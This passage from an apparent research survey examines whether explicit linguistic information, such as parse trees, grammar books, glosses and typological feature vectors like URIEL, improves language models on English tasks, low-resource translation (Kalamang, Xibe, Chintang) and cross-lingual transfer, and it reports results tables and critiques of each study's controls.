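| Model | Does one sentence imply the other? | The same, where the shortcut fails | Do they mean the same? | Questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
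| BERT | 84.1% | 53.3% | 92.4% | 60.7% |
| BERT, trained to parse | 84.4% | 56.7% | 91.9% | 58.8% |
| RoBERTa | 88.4% | 67.4% | 94.7% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained to parse | 87.7% | 64.5% | 94.9% | 66.5% |

The only sizeable gain is 3.4 points for BERT on the pairs where grammar matters most, and RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same pairs. Copies of BERT that differ only in their random seed can vary by more than this on such pairs, so both changes may be due to chance. Training the models to parse might also have overwritten something useful. To check, Glavaš and Vulić froze the original weights during the parsing step and trained only small added layers, but this didn't help either.

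The results looked better in other languages. Researchers trained a multilingual version of BERT to parse Turkish or Chinese, then trained it on a task with English examples and tested it in the language it had learned to parse. On questions about causes and effects, parsing raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 57.4% in Turkish and from 61.2% to 65.4% in Chinese. But training it to predict hidden words in the same sentences, without the trees, raised accuracy to 56.4% and 63.2%. Most of the Turkish gain and about half of the Chinese gain therefore came from training on more of the language.

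Training BERT to parse changed the vectors in its upper layers about as much as training it on sentence pairs did, and in a different way. BERT apparently learned something new from the trees that these tasks didn't require. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that the structure in dependency trees may not be the kind that helps with understanding.

### Trees attached to the input

Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, gave BERT a tree for every sentence, in both training and testing. An extra network updated each word's vector using only its neighbours in the tree. In one design this network sat on top of BERT, and a learned gate g combined the two vectors for each word:

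h = g × v + (1 − g) × z,

where v comes from BERT and z from the tree network. If the trees are unhelpful, the model can learn to keep g close to 1. In the other design, the tree vectors fed into BERT's own attention.

The main task was semantic role labelling, which means finding who did what to whom. The table shows F1 scores on newspaper text, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the trees | Words attached correctly | Tree network on top | Trees inside attention |
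|---|---|---|---|
| No trees | – | 87.48 | 87.48 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.20% | 87.45 | 87.36 |
| Parser trained on similar text | 92.66% | 87.39 | 87.52 |
| Human annotators | – | 90.12 | 90.97 |

Human-annotated trees raised the score by about three points, but trees from a good parser added nothing, even though the parser attached only about one word in 14 wrongly. If the benefit simply grew with accuracy, the parser's trees should have provided much of it. A likely reason they didn't is that the parser makes mistakes on the same difficult sentences as BERT, so its trees are correct mainly where BERT doesn't need them. The test was also slightly unfair to the parser, because the model was trained on human-annotated trees and so had little chance to learn to discount the parser's mistakes.

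The hand-made trees may also have contained part of the answer. The annotators who marked the roles attached their labels to phrases in these same trees, so a correct tree helps show where each answer begins and ends.

Human-annotated parse trees did not make BERT more robust to unfamiliar text. When Sachan and colleagues tested it on fiction and other genres, its score fell from 87.5 to 81.5 without the trees and from 90.1 to 83.9 with them, a relative drop of 6.9% in both cases.

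Even human-annotated parse trees didn't help with finding names of people, places and organisations (the score was 88.97 with them and 89.18 without). The most natural explanation is that the task doesn't need a tree, at least for a model that already uses the surrounding words.

### A sound pattern learned from text

A text model can acquire linguistic knowledge besides syntax without instruction. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, as in "an hour", and "a" before a consonant sound, as in "a university". The spelling is misleading in both examples, and a language model receives tokens without any sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this distinction in three small models with one to three billion parameters.

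Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier to separate the token vectors of words that take "a" from those of words that take "an". The training words had regular spellings, such as "banana" and "apple", and the test words were exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". The classifier got 41 of 41 exceptions right in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third. When they removed the classifier's direction d from every vector, a new classifier could no longer reliably separate the two groups. The information therefore lies almost entirely along a single direction, much like the rounding direction in speech models.

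Next, they invented words. They drew 500 random vectors that resembled those of real words, removed whatever part lay along d, and added back a chosen amount:

z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd.

The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", with the invented word in the gap. As α increased, its preference moved from "a" to "an". The invented words were not in any model's training data, so memory of individual words can't explain the result. The same method worked for patterns in Korean, Italian, French and Turkish, including a Turkish suffix that follows the same vowel rule as the plural.

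Kim and Lee then asked the models directly whether an invented word began with a vowel sound. Changing α affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently. A model can therefore use a distinction in its writing but not in its answers to questions about sound, so direct questions are a poor test of whether it has the knowledge.

The direction may also represent something narrower than sound, because Kim and Lee labelled each word by its use with "a" and "an" in Wikipedia, not by its recorded pronunciation. The models may have learned a class of words that follow "an" without linking it to vowels. That would be enough to choose the right article, and would explain why the direction helps little with questions about pronunciation. An explicit feature for initial vowels would then be redundant for choosing articles but would add new information for questions about pronunciation.

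### Learning a language from one book

Linguistic information is much less likely to be redundant when the model has never seen the language. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian Papua, has almost no text online, but a linguist has described it in a 500-page grammar. Tanzer and colleagues used this grammar in a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives the grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt, and must translate new sentences between Kalamang and English. The models did far better with this material than without it, which seemed to show that they could learn a language from a linguist's description.

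However, the book contains both prose explanations of rules and more than 1,000 translated examples that illustrate them. One example begins *bal se sor=at na*. Below it is a gloss, a piece-by-piece analysis in which *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish", *=at* marks an object and *na* means "consume".

Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated a grammar book's examples from its explanations and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). They scored the translations with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short character sequences and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

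| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples reformatted, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Examples reformatted, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up only 18% of the book's text, but on their own they gave about 85% of the whole book's gain when translating into Kalamang, and slightly more than all of it when translating into English. For translation into Kalamang, choosing a few examples that resembled the sentence being translated worked even better, and used less than a hundredth of the text.

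The explanations did raise the scores when they were the only material, by 11.6 and 14.8 points. But they also mention many Kalamang words, so the model may have used them as a dictionary. Aycock and colleagues found support for this: they could predict a prompt's score from the share of the test's words that appeared in it. However, this is only a correlation, and prompts with more words often contain more grammar as well. A more convincing test would keep every Kalamang word but make the rules false, for instance by claiming that *=at* marks the subject. If the scores didn't fall, the rules had contributed nothing.

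Glosses are also a linguist's analysis, so their effect complicates the conclusion that grammar doesn't help. Adding them to the reformatted examples raised Gemini's score for translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points, and raised the score of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 7.3 to 20.3. They made little difference to translation into English. This makes sense if grammar matters more for writing a language than for reading it. A reader who knows only "dog", "fish" and "consume" can guess who ate whom, but a writer has to put *=at* on the right word. However, glosses also translate each word, so part of the gain may again come from vocabulary.

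Grammar books helped even less with languages the model already had some ability in. The whole book changed Gemini's scores for Nepali by less than one point in either direction. The explanations alone lowered its scores for Guarani by about seven points.

### Where grammatical information helped

Aycock and colleagues also tested Gemini on two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. It had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words in a different order, and to write the gloss for a sentence. Explanations did no better on these tasks. Glossing accuracy was 21.0% with the explanations, 45.4% with the examples and 40.1% with the whole book.

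Aycock and colleagues got slightly better results when they replaced the prose with a list of Kalamang's traits from a database, such as its word order, and combined it with the examples. Glossing accuracy was 46.1%, and judgements of word order improved by up to three points over the examples alone. They conclude that models can use grammar when the task is relevant and the format is suitable. The evidence is thin, though, because the glossing test has only 447 words, and the share of whole words glossed correctly fell from 42.1% to 40.9%.

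### Repeats with newer models

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to make better use of such prompts. They trained it on other languages and rewarded each translation according to how closely it matched the reference. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few similar sentences and two passages from a grammar. They then repeated the training and the test with one kind of material missing.

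| Material removed | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Similar sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| All three | 17.0 | 19.7 |

These scores use a slightly different measure from those of Aycock and colleagues, but grammar again mattered least, even after training that rewarded the model for using whatever helped. This may be partly because the system picked the passages that shared the longest sequence with the sentence, which favours passages that mention the same words over those that explain the relevant rule.

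*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites an experiment on 16 languages in which grammar books also brought only modest gains and required a lot of computation. By contrast, Šnajdr and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models learned something about invented languages from descriptions of their grammar, though complex rules remained difficult. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen3-4B are far weaker than the best current models, so their results are poor evidence of what a leading model could do with the same book.

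### Applying the rules to a particular sentence

A person using a grammar book has to find the rules that matter for a sentence and work out how they apply. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this work for the model and tested it on translation into English from Xibe, a language of north-west China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. For each language they wrote about 80 short rules and linked each one to a feature or relation in a dependency tree, so that a program could select the rules relevant to a sentence.

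One prompt gave the model a dictionary and a plain list of the selected rules. The other presented the rules as a guide that follows the tree from the bottom up. For a sentence like "The old dog ate fish", the guide would first join "the" and "old" to "dog", then join "dog" and "fish" to "ate". At each step it explains the relation between the words and leaves a blank for the model's translation of the phrase.

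Like the grammar books, the plain list did not consistently improve on the dictionary alone. The guide did much better than the list. Another language model rated each translation from 0 to 100 for how much of the meaning it preserved. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in the experiment, the guide raised the rating from 43.2 to 65.1 on Chintang and from 59.7 to 63.3 on Xibe. For Qwen3-8B, the rating on Chintang rose from 24.4 to 45.6.

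This is the best evidence that format can explain a null result, though it doesn't isolate format. Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but the guide also specifies which word depends on which, and the list of rules doesn't. That information came from trees that people had drawn for the test sentences. A fairer comparison would add the tree to the plain list, so that only the presentation differed.

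The models could not produce such an analysis on their own. After training on completed guides, Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning in the right layout but often connected the wrong words. It scored 26.4 on Chintang, slightly below the 28.7 it reached after training on translations alone.

Parser-produced trees are more practical than human-annotated ones, and they seem to help in these languages. Purushothama, Thronson and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone*, added parses to prompts for translating Coptic. Syntax alone helped less than a dictionary, but adding it to the dictionary significantly improved results in models of different sizes. Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026), in *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, extended this to Beja, Chintang, Chukchi and Xibe. Human-annotated trees helped more, but parser-produced trees also gave consistent gains.

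This contrasts with the English experiment of Sachan and colleagues, where parser trees added nothing. The methods and tasks differ, but the simplest explanation is that BERT had already learned from text most of the information an English parser provides, while current models have had little chance to learn Chukchi grammar. The theory of priors also predicts this difference.

The hand-drawn trees for training a Xibe or Chintang parser come with an English translation of every sentence. These translations could serve as examples in the prompt, the kind of help that worked best and took the fewest resources for writing Kalamang. Pei and colleagues trained models on the translations but did not put the closest ones in the prompt. No one has compared the trees with the translations, so it is unclear whether the trees help more.

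## Databases of language types for choosing and guiding transfer

Typological databases record the same basic features, such as whether the verb comes before its object, for thousands of languages. When a language has little data, researchers can use these features to choose which other language to transfer from. They can also feed the features into a model so that it handles similar languages in similar ways.

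### From a language to a vector

The most widely used collection is URIEL, which Littell, Mortensen and colleagues compiled from several older databases (*URIEL and lang2vec*, 2017). One vector describes a language by 103 traits of its syntax, 28 of its sound system and 158 of its inventory of sounds, each coded 1 for present or 0 for absent. Littell and colleagues derived the inventory traits by using PanPhon to identify the kinds of sound in each language's PHOIBLE list. A second vector records which families and branches the language belongs to, so English has a 1 for Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic. A third gives the language's distance from fixed points on the globe.

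Littell and colleagues illustrate the coding with four syntactic traits. An adposition is a word like "in" that comes before the noun in some languages and after it in others.

| | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

URIEL measures the distance between two languages by the angle between their vectors. English and Malagasy share one trait, and each vector has length √2, so

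cos θ = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 1/2, which gives θ = 60°.

Dividing the angle by 90°, the largest possible between vectors of zeros and ones, gives a distance of 0.67. English and Kazakh are also 0.67 apart, and Malagasy and Kazakh are 1 apart. English shares prepositions with Malagasy and the position of the subject with Kazakh, but the distances don't show which trait English shares with which language.

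### Filling the gaps

The syntax sources covered 2,654 languages but had only 34% of the entries for them, and nothing on Slovak. Littell and colleagues filled the gaps by a weighted vote of the ten nearest languages, measuring nearness by family, location and known traits. For Slovak, languages like Czech get a lot of weight. When they hid known entries, the method predicted 92.93% of them correctly.

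*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) added five databases to URIEL, which raised the number of traits to 800 but left 87% of the entries empty. The paper also describes a serious fault in URIEL, which offered distances for 4,005 languages but silently used default values for the 1,281 that had no typological data. URIEL put the typological distance between Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly identical, at 0.90. In URIEL+ the distance is 0.00, although the database lacks the data to compare their sounds.

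Khan and colleagues tested several ways to fill the gaps by hiding 20% of the known values. The best, SoftImpute, uses a small number of patterns that explain most of the table. It was right 88.8% of the time, but filling each gap from the trait's average was right 80.2% of the time, because most known values are 0. SoftImpute missed 27% of the traits that languages had.

Language models can predict typological features better when they receive evidence about neighbouring languages. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) reported that Llama 3.1 70B achieved an F1 score of 0.909 with this evidence, but 0.465 with only the language's name, family and region. SoftImpute scored 0.821.

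All these tests use entries that linguists have recorded, and the missing ones may be harder to predict. Filling gaps from neighbours can make a language look more like its relatives than it is. If a language has changed its word order and nobody has recorded the change, the vote will probably fill in the family's usual order. The filled-in vector then mostly repeats information already in the family tree.

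### Predicting which language will help

Measuring transfer directly can take hundreds of training runs. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the results of ATLAS, an existing set of such runs that measured how much training on one language helps with another. It uses 387 language traits from two databases, Grambank and WALS, and covers 24 languages, or 552 ordered pairs.

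Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They hid every pair involving one language, trained the forest on the remaining pairs, and repeated this for each language. For comparison, they trained another forest on five simple facts about each language: its script, family, branch, region and amount of Wikipedia text. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured transfer, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

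| Information about the languages | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 387 typological traits | 0.705 |
| Five simple facts | 0.620 |
| Five typological traits | 0.597 |
| Best single trait, chosen using all languages | 0.622 |
| Best single trait, chosen without the hidden language | 0.467 |
| URIEL's six distances, in a simpler linear model | 0.095 |

The full set of traits did better than the simple facts, but 24 languages are too few to be sure of the difference. When Harmsen and colleagues resampled the languages, the plausible range for the difference was −0.11 to 0.41. When they chose each forest's settings without using the hidden language, the scores were almost equal, at 0.580 and 0.571. The advantage also disappeared when both forests had five pieces of information.

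Harmsen and colleagues conclude that the traits all encode one coarse signal, and that any one of them recovers most of it. The second claim is too strong, because the score of 0.622 comes from a trait chosen with the help of the test languages. But ten traits chosen without the hidden language reached 0.692, so a small part of the database seems to be enough.

The forest may be predicting scores from one language's traits without comparing the two languages. One language in each hidden pair still appeared in training with other partners, and some languages were poor sources for nearly every other language. Korean, Japanese, Welsh, Mandarin and Pashto had average transfer scores between −0.75 and −1.22, while the other 19 languages were between −0.23 and 0.02. If Welsh can be identified by its traits, the forest can predict a low score whatever the other language is. This would explain why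 a measure of overall similarity had a correlation of only 0.037, and why the forest's correlation fell to 0.405 when neither language had appeared in training.

A scrambled control could test this by giving each language the full profile of another. If the forest still scored about 0.7, it would be using the traits only to identify languages. But Harmsen and colleagues scrambled only the WALS traits. With Grambank alone, the forest scored 0.780. Adding the real WALS traits lowered the score to 0.705, while adding scrambled ones lowered it to 0.751. The real traits apparently did more harm because the forest found patterns in them that held only among the training languages.

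### The answer depends on the task

Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared measures of similarity on 263 languages. For each target language, they picked the most similar source language by one measure and calculated how many points lower it scored than the best available source. The table shows the average loss for parsing and for two systems that classify sentences by topic.

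| Task | Similar syntax | Close in the family tree | Shared words or character sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Topics, from character sequences | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Topics, from multilingual BERT's vectors | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Similarity in syntax was the best guide for parsing, as expected, but it beat the family tree by only one point. Close relatives nearly always have similar syntax, while unrelated languages can be similar or very different, so typology adds more when a language has no close relative with training data. Trying the three languages with the most similar syntax and keeping the best reduced the loss in parsing to three points.

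Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that detail helps in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*. They trained a program to rank source languages for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program scores 1 if it ranks the top five languages in the correct order. Replacing typological distances with a full list of shared traits raised the score by 0.148 on average. Most of this gain came from older networks without multilingual pretraining, where using URIEL's traits raised the score from 0.385 to 0.721.

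But when the program also had information about the texts, such as how many words they shared, the full list added only about 0.01. The same source languages appeared in training and testing, so here too the list may have helped the program recognise sources good for most targets. For both pretrained models, distance in the family tree was the most important single input.

### Better distances from the same database

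Many of the 800 traits in URIEL+ overlap. In the small example above, "subject after verb" is the reverse of "subject before verb", so the position of the subject counts twice. If we keep only the first column of each pair, the distance between English and Malagasy falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

Ng, Hoang and Lee (2025), in *Less is More*, therefore kept only the traits that vary least between similar languages. LangRank, a tool for choosing source languages, ranked them up to 7.8% better with 300 traits than with all 800. This was the best result across four ways of selecting traits and seven set sizes, so part of the gain may be luck. In a follow-up on nine datasets, the same selection method brought no clear improvement on any, and part-of-speech tagging got slightly worse on one.

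That follow-up, *Modality Matching Matters* (Ng, Khan and colleagues, 2025), changed the distances themselves. URIEL+ places English at a single point near London, so the paper instead represented each language by where its speakers live. It also placed the family tree in a curved space that has room for its many branches, and grouped overlapping traits so that they no longer counted separately.

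The grouped traits reduced the loss caused by choosing a poor source language from 6.2 to 3.8 points on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The new family distance reduced this loss from 12.5 to 8.0 points in translation, but raised it from 38.1 to 40.8 on classifying texts in hundreds of languages by topic. A plain average of the three new distances beat the URIEL+ baseline on seven of the nine datasets, but its loss on the topic task was 46.7 points. The average is a reasonable default for a designer who doesn't know which kind of similarity matters, but it can lead to a very poor choice of source language.

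### Feeding the vector into a model

A model that receives a typological vector can learn from many languages and share more between those with similar traits, whereas choosing a source language is an all-or-nothing decision. In an early experiment that Littell and colleagues cite, a network learned to predict the sounds of Italian words from Italian, French and Romanian pronunciations. Its perplexity was 4.93 with an arbitrary label for each language and 4.24 with URIEL's sound traits. A network trained on Italian alone had a perplexity of 4.36, so adding French and Romanian made predictions worse with the labels but better with the traits.

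An arbitrary label is no help with a language absent from training, but a typological vector is available for any language in the database. Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues (2020), in *UDapter*, used this in a parser built on multilingual BERT. They froze BERT's weights and added adapters, which are small trainable layers. A language's 289 URIEL traits, t, pass through a small network to give a vector l of 32 numbers, and a learned matrix W then produces the weights θ of the adapters and the parsing layer:

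l = MLP(t), θ = Wl.

Languages with similar vectors l therefore get similar parsers. Üstün and colleagues trained the system on 13 languages and tested it on 30 others. The score is the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the right word with the right relation.

| Parser | 13 training languages | 30 new languages |
|---|---|---|
| All of BERT trained, no language information | 83.0 | 35.3 |
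| Adapters, no language information | 85.0 | 32.9 |
| Adapters generated from typology | 87.3 | 36.5 |

Generating weights from typological traits improved scores on new languages by 3.6 points over ordinary adapters, but by only 1.2 over training all of BERT. It also makes the system larger, so some of the 3.6-point gain may come from the added size.

A further control learned a vector for each training language from scratch and gave each new language the vector of a relative. On ten new languages for which the main comparison includes this control, it averaged 40.3, compared with 50.0 for the parser with typology and 49.5 for the parser with no language information. The gap between the control and typology therefore comes mostly from the harm done by borrowing a vector fitted to another language, and is weak evidence that detailed description helps. Giving each language the traits of another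 would better test whether the content of the traits matters.

How a model uses the vector also matters. Üstün and colleagues cite a 2016 parser that did worse with typological information attached to each word than with arbitrary language labels. The more recent LinguAlchemy uses the vectors as training targets, adding a penalty that pushes a model's representation of a text towards the URIEL vector for the text's language. It aims to help with languages absent from training.

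The quality of the language descriptions made little difference to LinguAlchemy. Khan and colleagues found that replacing URIEL with URIEL+ raised accuracy from 76.13% to 76.43% on classifying news and from 72.95% to 73.16% on identifying what a user wants. On judging similarity of meaning, correlation rose from 0.008 to 0.012, which they report as a 50% improvement, but both values are too low to be useful. Accuracy also barely changed when Ng, Hoang and Lee used fewer traits. A rough indication of which languages are alike seems to be enough for this method.

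A network can also learn much of a language's description from text. *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction* (2017) took language vectors from a translation model trained on 1,017 languages and used them to predict the traits recorded in URIEL. The vectors were particularly useful for word order and case marking. But a model needs text in a language to learn its vector, and a linguist may have described a language that has almost none.

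### What one value per trait leaves out

This format makes descriptions too coarse. URIEL can give a language a 1 for two competing word orders, but it doesn't record how often speakers use each. Suppose language A puts the verb before the object 90% of the time, B does so 50% of the time and C always does. If the sources list both orders as normal in A and B, both get the vector (1, 1) and C gets (1, 0). A is then at distance 0 from B and 0.5 from C. With the actual proportions, A is at distance 0.43 from B and 0.07 from C, so the coding reverses which language is closer to A.

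A single value also hides differences within a language. German puts the verb second in main clauses and last in most subordinate ones, so the most useful source language might depend on the kind of clause. When databases disagree, URIEL+ by default records a trait as present if any of them reports it, so a mistake in one database can add a trait that the language doesn't have.

Languages with few recorded traits cause a different problem. Harmsen and colleagues at first left out languages with less than 70% of their Grambank entries filled in. Adding Telugu, Thai and Indonesian, which have 40% to 70%, raised the correlation for pairs of unseen languages from 0.405 to 0.514. Adding Central Kurdish, which has 8%, then lowered it to −0.012. Wang, Ng and colleagues note that gaps are most common in low-resource languages, where designers most need a substitute for data.
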